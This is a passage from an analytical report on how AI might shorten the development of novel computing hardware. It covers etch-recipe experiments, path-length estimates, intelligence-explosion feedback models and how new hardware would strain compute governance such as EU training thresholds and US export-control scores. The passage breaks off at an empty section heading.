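Memories need further tests of how many times they can be written and how long they keep their data. TSMC qualified one version of its resistive memory for 100,000 write cycles in 2025, according to its annual report. That is plenty for storing software that rarely changes, but an accelerator's working memory can go through that many writes in a fraction of a second. The company's magnetic memory passed a test for use in cars the same year, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million cycles. Both were second-generation products, so a new memory material can pass qualification, but the manufacturer has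 to repeat much of the work for each new version and market.

AI could help engineers stop a reliability test early when a device is likely to fail. They measure the chips before, during and after the stress, and software might recognise a drift in the first hundred hours that usually ends in failure, which would save weeks of testing. This is less useful for a device that passes, because customers will want to see the full test. For a new material, there are also no earlier failures to train the software on.

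### Engineers and algorithms tune an etch

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known comparison of people and AI in process development. Lam Research, which makes etching equipment, had engineers and algorithms compete to find settings for the same etch, a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. The contest took place in a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison and would have cost too much.

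The players were three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three varieties of Bayesian optimisation, the method that most self-driving laboratories use to choose experiments. A player chose a recipe, which combined settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and received measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target.

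The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms had no knowledge of etching and started from 32 random recipes. They reached the target for less in only 13 of 300 attempts. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when the engineer went first. Engineers made quick progress at first but then struggled to get all the measurements right at once, because they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. An algorithm can change them all together. When it took over from the best engineer at the right moment and searched within limits that engineer had set, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little information, and a later one wasted money on the engineer's less effective recipes.

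The combined method halved the cost, but it may not have halved the time. Engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 of their batches. The algorithms tested one recipe at a time, and $52,000 would pay for up to 26 single-recipe batches. The combined method therefore took between 10 and 26 batches, depending on when the engineers handed over to the algorithm. In a real factory, each batch has to wait for a machine and a microscope, so an algorithm that proposes several recipes at once might finish sooner even if it cost more.

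The experiment covered one step in a simulator, and engineers might be more reluctant to hand a real process over to an algorithm. Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to resist recipes that come without an explanation, and to intervene when an algorithm tries something that looks wasteful. Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about plasma chemistry, so they might do better than the 2023 algorithms at the start of the search, but that would need a separate test. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025), a more recent paper on etch recipes, still used ranges of settings specified by senior and junior engineers.

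For a new material, the handover would probably come later. An engineer who has etched silicon dioxide for seven years has a good idea of where to begin with it, but knows much less about a compound nobody has etched before.

### AI in working factories

Factories use AI more for running established processes than for developing new ones. In defect analysis, software sorts microscope images of flaws and looks for patterns across the wafer. A ring of bad chips near the edge has a different cause from a scratch or a random scatter, and a program can compare thousands of wafers to find which machine the affected ones share. In virtual metrology, a model uses a machine's sensor readings to predict results such as film thickness. The factory can then measure fewer wafers directly and notice sooner when a machine begins to drift. Both methods learn from large numbers of similar wafers, which are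 available only for established products.

Manufacturers are extending similar methods to later steps. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) worked with the equipment maker ASM Pacific Technology, using Bayesian optimization to automate the search for laser processes that cut a wafer into chips (*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*).

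The reported gains are mostly modest, and few come with enough detail to check. The consultancy McKinsey gives estimates, and SEMI, the equipment industry's association, gives a projection in its white paper *From Hype to Impact* (2025).

| Use of AI | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Validating new machines | More than 20% less time | TSMC's own figure |
| Checking a machine after a breakdown | About 15 hours saved each time (30%) | McKinsey estimate |
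| Approving a change to a process | Up to 20% less time | McKinsey estimate |
| Wafers processed per machine | 3–5% more | McKinsey estimate |
| Yield and machine availability | Up to 20% better | SEMI projection |

TSMC also uses AI to decide when to clean its chambers and scheduling software to keep its machines busy, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not disclose what the scheduling achieves. Many manufacturers still struggle to show a measurable return from such projects, according to Smart Industry's *Smart manufacturing*.

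A factory can use a faster machine to shorten the wait or to process more wafers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) warns against treating higher throughput as a shorter cycle time, and the queueing formula shows why higher throughput doesn't always shorten it. The machine that is busy 90 percent of the time has an average wait of nine hours. If AI makes it 5 percent faster and the number of wafers stays the same, it is busy 86 percent of the time and the wait falls to under six hours. But if the factory also starts 5 percent more wafers, the wait is almost as long as before. Demand for AI chips is so high that most factories will surely start more wafers.

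Final testing could also become quicker. Wang discusses a study at the chipmaker NXP in which researchers proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the test items for some chips. The share of testing time saved could be quite different, since some items take much longer than others. Engineers need more measurements at this stage for a new device because they are still learning how it fails.

### Physics, equipment and organisation

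Most of these delays have more than one cause, but one usually dominates.

| Delay | Typical length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Processing inside the machines | At most 15 days per run, if Rapidus meets its target | Physics |
| Accelerated ageing | 2–7 weeks for silicon, often months for a new material | Physics |
| Waiting for machines and for the rest of the batch | Most of a 120-day run | Equipment |
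| Building a factory and raising its output | 3–5 years | Equipment |
| Analysing a failed device | A day to two weeks | Organisation |
| Reviewing a change to a process | 9–12 months | Organisation and physics |

The time needed to review a process change depends on both test planning and wafer processing. McKinsey says AI can use data from earlier changes to recommend how many wafers to test and which measurements matter most. Cutting the review time by 20 percent would save about two months. The remaining time includes making and testing several groups of wafers, and two consecutive 120-day runs alone take eight months.

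Companies can also lose or gain time through how they organise their work. The Chip History Center's *Faster learning cycles* describes chipmakers that centralised or outsourced their laboratories to save money, just as new materials were making analysis more important. Analyses that had taken a day or less then took one to two weeks. In the worst case, a company lost 13 days in each learning cycle, putting it a quarter of a year behind after seven cycles. By contrast, TSMC moved its 2-nanometre process from research to its factories 20 percent faster than the previous generation, and credits closer cooperation between its research and manufacturing teams.

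The faster the factory, the larger the share of the development cycle AI can save by speeding up analysis. If a run takes 120 days and analysis takes two weeks, cutting the analysis to one day shortens the cycle by about 10 percent. If urgent wafers take 15 days, the same improvement shortens their cycle by almost half. A developer of new hardware would therefore gain most from AI on a small production line with short queues, or by paying a factory to process its wafers first.

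## How much shorter the whole path could become

AI has made some device simulations thousands of times faster, but a reliability test takes about as long as before. How much sooner a new kind of hardware could reach volume production therefore depends on how much of the total time each step takes. Some researchers think chip technology could improve faster and faster once AI does the research, whereas an engineer at a Samsung chip factory expects AI to raise chip output only slightly.

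### Adding up the cycles

Every learning cycle combines thinking and physical work. Thinking includes choosing the experiment, designing the sample or circuit, and analysing the measurements. Physical work includes growing films, processing wafers and ageing chips in an oven. Time in a queue for a machine also counts as physical here, because faster thinking does not shorten it. If the cycles run one after another, the total time is

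T = Σ nᵢ (cᵢ + pᵢ) + w

For each stage i, nᵢ is the number of cycles, cᵢ the thinking time per cycle and pᵢ the physical time per cycle. The sum covers all stages, and w is the time lost waiting for money or customers.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary device that needs 20 years to get from a material to the start of volume production, with no waiting. All the numbers are illustrative, though the physical times in the last two stages are typical of advanced silicon chips.

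| Stage | Cycles | Thinking per cycle | Physical time per cycle | Total | Thinking ten times faster | Physical time also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material and single device | 50 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 5.8 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Device model, circuit and layout | 6 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 4.6 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Fabrication process | 14 | 7 weeks | 17 weeks | 6.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.5 years |
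| Reliability testing | 4 | 12 weeks | 29 weeks | 3.2 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Whole path | | | | 20 years | 12.8 years | 6.8 years |

Thinking takes up 8 of the 20 years, or 40 percent. If AI makes it ten times faster, those 8 years shrink to 0.8, but the 12 years of physical work remain, so the whole path takes 12.8 years. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56. The same law limits the gains from faster mask software. Making thinking a hundred times faster would save only another nine months, and the path would still take 12 years even if thinking were instant.

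To get below 12 years, AI has to reduce the physical work. The last column assumes that AI chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of cycles in each stage, and that it spends twice as long thinking about each remaining experiment, which keeps the total thinking time at 0.8 years. Without the extra thinking time, the path would take 6.4 years.

The result depends heavily on the guess that thinking takes up 40 percent of the path. If the share were 20 percent, the two totals would be 16.4 and 8.4 years, and at 60 percent they would be 9.2 and 5.2 years. The share also varies between stages, and in an advanced factory it can be as low as a tenth.

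Delays caused by a lack of money or urgency make the proportional gain smaller. Such delays added about ten years to the development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. With five years of delay, the imaginary device would take 25 years today, and the two faster versions would take 17.8 and 11.8 years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar effect in AI research itself, which they call a growth spurt. If a program has two necessary parts and AI improves only one, overall progress speeds up until the other part accounts for most of the computation, and then stalls. Hardware research could also go through a growth spurt, with a burst of new designs that then wait a long time to be manufactured.

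### Parallel experiments and failed candidates

The formula assumes one experiment per cycle, but laboratories can often run several at once. Suppose each new film has a 5 percent chance of meeting a target, independently of the others. A laboratory that grows one film at a time needs 20 rounds on average. With ten films per round, the average falls to 2.5 rounds. With fifty, it falls to 1.1, but most of the films are wasted. Growing more films in parallel cannot bring the average below one round, and that round still takes its full physical time.

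Parallel work helps much less when one problem hides another. If a bent wafer spoils the alignment of a later layer, engineers may have to fix that before they can see that the layer also has too much resistance. When three problems are hidden one behind another, finding them takes at least three factory runs, and confirming the last fix takes a fourth. At 120 days per run, that is nearly 16 months, however many wafers each run includes.

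Adding researchers has a similar drawback, because some of them will do the same work. Economists often allow for this by counting research effort S as S^λ, with λ below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses λ = 3/4 as one test of its results. With that value, ten times as many researchers would produce 5.6 times as much. Economists disagree about the right value, and the duplication may be milder if the workforce grows gradually.

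AI could make the research workforce grow suddenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. But those AI researchers would have to share the deposition chambers and wafers that people use now.

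Failed candidates add more time. EUV lithography and hafnium oxide memory have survived so far, but companies have abandoned others, such as phase-change memory. If a company tries three materials in turn, and the first two each fail after eight years before the third succeeds after another 12.8, it has a product after 28.8 years. Rejecting the first two after two years each would cut the total to 16.8 years. That saves 12 years, more than the 7.2 that tenfold faster thinking saves on a successful path.

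AI could therefore help a lot by identifying bad candidates early, but the flaws that end a project late often involve random variation or slow damage, which simulations tend to leave out. The company could instead develop all three materials at once and finish in 12.8 years, but it would need about three times the wafers and money.

### A feedback loop in chip technology

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a loop that could make progress much faster than in the 20-year example. In this loop, AI does all the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Better chips then make it possible to train and run better AI, which designs still better chips.

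A loop of this kind doesn't necessarily speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure the balance with a number r. This is how many times the output doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, the loop accelerates. They estimate it in steps:

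| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Historical data on all inputs to hardware research | About 5 |
| Thinking alone, assumed to be 60 percent of the inputs | About 3 |
| Better chips also make the AI researchers more capable | About 6 |
| The easier improvements run out | About 4 |
| Current chip technology approaches its limits | Lower, but still well above 1 |

They conclude from this that the chip-technology loop is about 65 percent likely to sustain acceleration by itself. They describe their work as a rough research note, and their estimate doesn't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

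If r were 4 and a constant share of the gains went back into research, each doubling of the research effort would take one eighth as long as the one before. After a doubling that took two years, the next would take three months and the one after that 11 days. A single wafer takes about four months to make, so the calculation soon gives a pace that no factory could match.

Forethought partly accounts for this. It expects a lag of "many months" while factories adopt a new technology and print the chips, and it thinks AI will eventually shorten the lags. But r is defined in terms of the quantity of inputs, not time. A thousand-hour oven test may take up a small part of a research budget, but doubling the budget does not shorten the test. The 60 percent for thinking is also a share of inputs, and the share of time spent thinking may differ.

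The loop's components also differ in speed. A new chip design can often go straight to an existing factory, whereas an improved EUV machine has to be built and installed first. Forethought says basic materials science can have "very long time lags", but does not expect these to hold back the whole loop, because it considers materials science a smaller driver of progress than chip design and ASML's research. That argument is reasonable for chips in general, but it is less encouraging for new kinds of hardware, many of which depend on materials science.

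Novel hardware matters more for how far the improvement could go. Forethought estimates that chip technology can improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. The total improvement could be about a millionfold if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). That leaves room for a ten-thousandfold improvement from novel hardware. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow even larger gains.

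These estimates suggest an indirect way AI could bring new hardware sooner. At Moore's old pace of a doubling every two years, the industry would use up a hundredfold improvement in about 13 years. If AI tripled that pace, that would take a little over four years. Chipmakers would then have a strong reason to pay for alternatives, much as they finally paid for EUV when the older lithography became too cumbersome.

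Hardware research plays a smaller role in a later model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't do that, but the result means that progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Hafnium oxide has already spent twice that long in its later stages. If the simulation is roughly right, most of the acceleration would have to happen on hardware that is already in production or close to it.

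Forecasters think a strong acceleration is possible but unlikely in the near term. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

### An engineer's estimate from the factory

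A Samsung engineer who develops AI for a chip factory in the United States expects much less. He estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed starting tomorrow, chip output would grow 20 to 30 percent faster over the next two to three years, even with working humanoid robots.

| | Growth per year without such AI | Growth per year with it |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% |
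| Chips at 7 nanometres or below | 14% | 16.8–18.2% |

After three years, factories would be making only 8 to 11 percent more advanced chips than they would have made anyway.

The engineer accepts that AI could do his colleagues' office work. He thinks it could make some engineering tasks a hundred or more times faster, so that they no longer cause delays. But someone would still have to assemble the lithography machines, pour the concrete and run wafers through the factory to find out why chips fail. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. He thinks robots would add little because advanced factories already automate nearly everything except repairs.

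He calls the 20 to 30 percent a guess, based on his experience and on published construction times. One of his main inputs also needs checking with ASML, because he gives the company's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. He treats the supply of these machines as a major limit on growth, so the error matters.

His estimate is about the number of chips and doesn't directly measure the time needed to develop a new device. It conflicts mainly with Forethought's separate loop for chip production, in which robots build the factories. Forethought itself expects lags of years in that loop, though it thinks the loop would very likely accelerate eventually. A new memory that fits an existing production line would avoid many of the limits on the engineer's list, because the first test chips wouldn't need a new factory.

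The yield part of his argument applies directly to new devices. Engineers cannot yet predict yield without running wafers, and he says he would change his mind if AI could do this accurately. That breakthrough would also shorten the longest stage in the 20-year example more than any other would.

Chan and colleagues take a position between the two. They think AI could cause a very rapid acceleration, but expect it to start in software, because companies can use an improved AI system almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They write that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much if it has to wait for experiments, special materials and regulators.

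### Moore's law and the returns to research

Both camps can find support in the history of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues compared this steady growth with the research that went into it. They divided the total research spending of about 40 chip and equipment companies by graduates' wages to estimate how many researchers the money could have paid for.

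"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates from research spending that the number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at roughly 35 percent a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of counting the whole industry's research spending give a drop of between 8-fold and 26-fold, and the drop for Intel alone was 347-fold. The paper presents these drops as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

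But those researchers also achieved an extraordinary amount. Over the same period, density rose about three-million-fold. Bloom and colleagues relate the two with the equation

growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S

where A is the density, S the research effort and α a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For Moore's law, they divide the 7 percent annual fall in productivity by the 35 percent growth in density, which gives β = 0.2.

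With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density makes the next one 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as hard, so the industry needed about 15 percent more research each time to keep up the pace. For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so after each doubling of productivity it takes more than ten times as much research to sustain the same growth. Chip research has some of the best returns that Bloom and colleagues measured. Its productivity fell so fast because the industry kept expanding its research effort and doubled density many times.

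Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" because today's researchers are doubling a density already millions of times higher than it was in 1970, so it is not surprising that more of them are needed. The objection is partly about which measure to use. A company that has to double performance every two years to stay in business will still find that each doubling costs more.

Under this equation, if research effort grows steadily, density grows 1/β times as fast, or five times. This matches the r of about 5 that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from, although they measure calculations per dollar instead of density. So chip research probably did have large returns, at least in the past.

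But those returns came from spending on people, wafers and equipment together, so we can't tell from the historical data what would have happened if the industry had employed a hundred times as many researchers with the same number of machines. The data also cover a single technology, which companies improved in small steps while selling it. A new device has no sales to finance such steps, and nobody knows its β.

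### How much faster research has become

There are still few reliable measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and most concern software. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available evidence in September 2026. In a survey by the AI research organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

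If these speed-ups applied to all the thinking in the 20-year example, the path would shrink as follows:

| Speed-up of thinking | Length of the path |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 17.7 years |
| 2 times | 16 years |
| 4 times | 14 years |

Even at the highest figure, the path would be at most six years shorter. Hardware researchers may gain less than programmers, because hardware results take longer to arrive and are harder to check automatically. There seems to be no comparable measurement for hardware research as a whole, and the best-known figure for materials research came from the preprint that MIT disowned.

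Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI already improves itself fast enough for its progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They roughly calculate that for this to happen, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The best Claude models have gained 16 points since early 2025. Even if Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold gain is accurate, that is only 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

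That is below the threshold, but the effect per point seems to be rising. Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The threshold also applies only to AI software, so crossing it would not mean that chip development had become self-sustaining too.

AI may also be taking the easier improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested six AI models on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with up to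 $10,000 each to spend, and contributed little.

Progress could be uneven across the stages of hardware development. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can check the answer. They suggest that computational chemistry for new materials could benefit, while progress in messier fields stays slow. Digital chip design is well suited to checking by computer, whereas fabrication is messier.

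Under cautious assumptions, the 20-year path in the example might shrink to about 11 years. This assumes that AI makes thinking three times as fast, that better-chosen experiments halve the number of cycles for the material, the device and the circuit, and that the factory needs 11 runs instead of 14. Reliability testing still takes as many rounds as before. Each of these gains goes somewhat beyond what anyone has shown on a complete project, though none requires AI to predict yield or replace an oven test. A company that had to wait for money or start again with another material would need longer.

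### A moving target

A shorter path may not lead customers to adopt the new hardware sooner. The digital silicon accelerators it has to beat will keep improving, and AI helps their designers too.

Suppose a laboratory shows a device that promises ten times as many calculations per dollar as today's accelerators. The table shows how much conventional accelerators would have improved by the time the device is ready for volume production.

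| Development time | Incumbent doubles every two years | Incumbent doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 years | 84 times better | 7,100 times better |
| 11 years | 45 times better | 2,000 times better |
| 6.8 years | 11 times better | 110 times better |

If the incumbent keeps to the slower pace, even a device developed in 6.8 years arrives just too late. If AI also doubles the incumbent's pace, the device must be ready in little more than three years to have any advantage. In this example, AI cuts the development time by two thirds, but the new hardware ends up worse off than it would be with a 6.8-year path against an incumbent without AI.

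The faster pace is plausible for a year or two. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports interviewees' guesses that an AI chip designer thinking a hundred times as fast as people could raise calculations per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 in a year. A perfect graphics processor might be 10 to 100 times better than today's. These are guesses about capabilities that did not exist at the time, but existing factories could make such chips, which would not need a new device.

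Better software makes existing chips even harder to beat. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by about two thirds every year. On NanoGPT, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. Many such gains would carry over to a new chip, but others depend on the existing chip's memory and number formats. If gains specific to existing chips were only 20 percent a year, they would still compound to a factor of about 3.5 over 6.8 years. The world's AI computing capacity also grows about 3.3-fold a year, which gives programmers more reason to write for the chips already in wide use.

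AI agents that rewrite software could weaken the incumbent's advantage, as OpenAI found when it moved extra models to its Jalapeño chip. The incumbent might also lose its lead for other reasons. Forethought sees room for no more than a hundredfold improvement in current technology, so reaching the largest numbers in the table would require new hardware. Power supplies may limit the growth of data centres before that, which would favour a device that uses much less energy per calculation. Some of the best new algorithms seem to help only with more computing power, so progress in software could increase the demand for better chips.

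Higher AI revenues could also shorten the wait for funding. EUV lithography moved faster whenever large chipmakers decided they needed it, and AI companies with growing computing bills may be more willing to finance a risky alternative. They would have to start before current chips stop improving, though, because a device that needs 11 more years of development will not be ready for a company whose chips reach that point in five.

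New materials can compete more easily when they go into the incumbent's own chips. A better insulator between stacked layers, or a denser memory on the same silicon, only has to outperform the layer or memory cell it replaces, not the whole accelerator, and it doesn't need its own software. It also benefits from every other improvement to the chip.

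## What a shorter path would mean for governing AI through hardware

Governments already regulate AI partly through the chips it runs on. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and the European Union places extra duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of computation to train a model. Officials wrote these rules for digital silicon chips that only a few companies can make. Some of the rules may not fit a different kind of hardware, and if AI brings that hardware sooner, officials will have less time to change them.

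### What makes computing power governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms or talent:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
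- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and compare their speed, memory and connections.
- A concentrated supply chain produces it. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using EUV lithography machines that only ASML sells.

The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties. A government that wants to keep chips from a buyer needs the cooperation of only a few companies in a few countries.

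In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues doubted that new hardware would change this soon. They expected neuromorphic chips to need the silicon supply chain in the short term and called optical computing mostly speculative, but GESDA now considers photonics close to a commercial breakout. Whether the 2024 argument still holds depends largely on where companies can make the new hardware.

| | Made in today's leading factories | Made in older factories | Needs a new supply chain |
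|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A new transistor material in an advanced process | Some photonic and analogue chips | Superconducting logic |
| Detectable | As now, unless it needs much less power | Less so, if it needs much less power | Probably, because of the cooling equipment |
| Excludable | As now | Weakly, since many more companies could make it | Strongly at first, for whoever controls the supply |
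| Quantifiable | Yes, if the circuit stays digital | Often doubtful | Yes for digital logic, otherwise doubtful |
| Concentrated supply | As now | Much less so in manufacturing | Very much so at first, but perhaps in another country |

A new material in one of TSMC's advanced processes would change little. The factory would still need ASML's machines, and a buyer who can't get today's chips couldn't get the new ones either.

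Hardware that older factories can make would be difficult to control. For example, the parts of a photonic circuit are about as large as the wavelength of its light, so a factory can print them without EUV machines, and many countries have suitable production lines. But a complete accelerator also needs lasers or fast converters, ordinary digital chips and a lot of memory, and a government could restrict those instead. Know-how would also remain scarce for some time, because a factory needs many rounds of wafers to reach a good yield.

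Efficient hardware could also be harder to detect because it draws less power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Hardware that needed a hundredth of the energy would draw 1.5 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles.

Companies at the frontier would probably use more efficient hardware to train larger models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that a small number of developers will keep building the most capable models as long as more computation brings better results. More efficient hardware would therefore first weaken control over models a few years behind the frontier, because many more people could train them unnoticed.

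### Training thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations counts as a systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California law adopted later that year set a threshold of 10²⁶.

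Developers can estimate the total from the size of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

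This formula is based on the model rather than the chip, so a developer could also use it for a conventional neural network trained on a photonic machine. The other usual method multiplies the chips' speed by their running time and the share of their capacity used. It requires a speed in operations per second, which some new devices don't have.

Neither method works well for spiking networks, in which artificial neurons are active only when something triggers them. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that a neuromorphic system could be powerful and still use very few floating-point operations. One of their main examples, IBM's NorthPole, is weak. It ran a language model with 3 billion parameters very efficiently, but it is a digital chip and the model was conventional, so anyone can count its operations. The argument is much stronger for chips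 that learn continuously, because their training has no clear end at which to count the total operations.

Cheaper hardware could let many more companies cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Sastry and colleagues assume that renting one of Nvidia's H100 accelerators costs about $5.60 an hour and that training uses 30 percent of its peak speed. At those figures, 10²⁵ operations cost about $52 million. Hardware that performed ten times as many calculations per dollar would reduce this to about $5 million. The European Commission would then have to supervise all the companies above the threshold or raise it. Article 51(3) of the Act lets the Commission raise the threshold without a new law, but Ansari points out that no formula adjusts it automatically.

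### The export-control score

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence. It introduced the present controls in October 2022 and rewrote the main entry a year later. Since then it has used a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations. L is the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ.

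An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. So 2 × M is 990, and

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840.

A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both, because the score is speed multiplied by bit length. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the score by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

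In the October 2023 version, a data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This covers small, advanced chips that a buyer could combine. The H100, at about 814 square millimetres, has a density of 19.5. A milder category covers some weaker chips.

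The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the entry again in January 2025 and corrected it a month later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The score remains in use. Companies applying for a licence to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to a copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

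Even some digital chips have been hard to classify. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University asked BIS to clarify whether the controls covered general-purpose processors that can also run AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024).

### The same score for an analogue chip

In an analogue in-memory chip, each memory cell multiplies a voltage by its electrical conductance to produce a current. Voltages and currents vary continuously, so they have no bit length, and an exporter would have to choose a substitute for it.

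Suppose a chip performs 800 trillion operations a second. Its inputs come from converters that turn 8-bit numbers into voltages, and engineers can set each cell to 16 distinguishable levels, which amounts to 4 bits. The exporter could also calculate an effective bit length from the noise:

effective bits = (signal-to-noise ratio in decibels − 1.76) / 6.02

A ratio of 32 decibels gives about 5 bits. The three choices lead to quite different scores:

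| Source of the bit length | Bits | TPP | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input converters | 8 | 6,400 | Yes |
| Noise | 5 | 4,000 | No |
| Levels in each cell | 4 | 3,200 | No |

The converters seem the most natural choice, since the rule uses the longer of the two numbers. But a photonic chip that receives its light directly from a sensor or another photonic chip may have no input converter. The noise figure changes with temperature, so the same chip could have a higher score in a cold room.

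The speed can be unclear too. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells completes a million multiply-and-add steps at each reading. If its currents settle in 10 nanoseconds, it could in theory be read 100 million times a second, and 2 × M would be 200. If its output converters can handle only 10 million readings a second, 2 × M would be 20. Either figure could be taken as the theoretical maximum. The neuromorphic system BrainScaleS performs no separate multiplications to count.

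Performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area, can also fail as a measure. The area includes only silicon with three-dimensional transistors, the kind used in advanced processes. An analogue chip from an older factory may contain none, which would make the area zero and the performance density undefined.

Under the 2022 rules, exporters multiplied the speed of analogue units by a bit length of 8, which would give this chip a score of 6,400. In October 2023, after companies complained that the rules were too complex, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that provision and three others with simpler paragraphs, as it explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A note to the entry still lists in-memory processors among its examples, so BIS evidently means to cover some of them.

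An earlier score, composite theoretical performance, became outdated in a similar way. The United States used it to rate computers until 2006, when officials dropped it because it had not kept pace with changes in computer architecture, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old score gave clusters of cheap, widely available processors the same rating as specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security. Its replacement counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gave vector processors, a type used in supercomputers, three times the weight of others. AI later came to rely on much shorter numbers, and BIS needed another score.

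### Checks built into the chip

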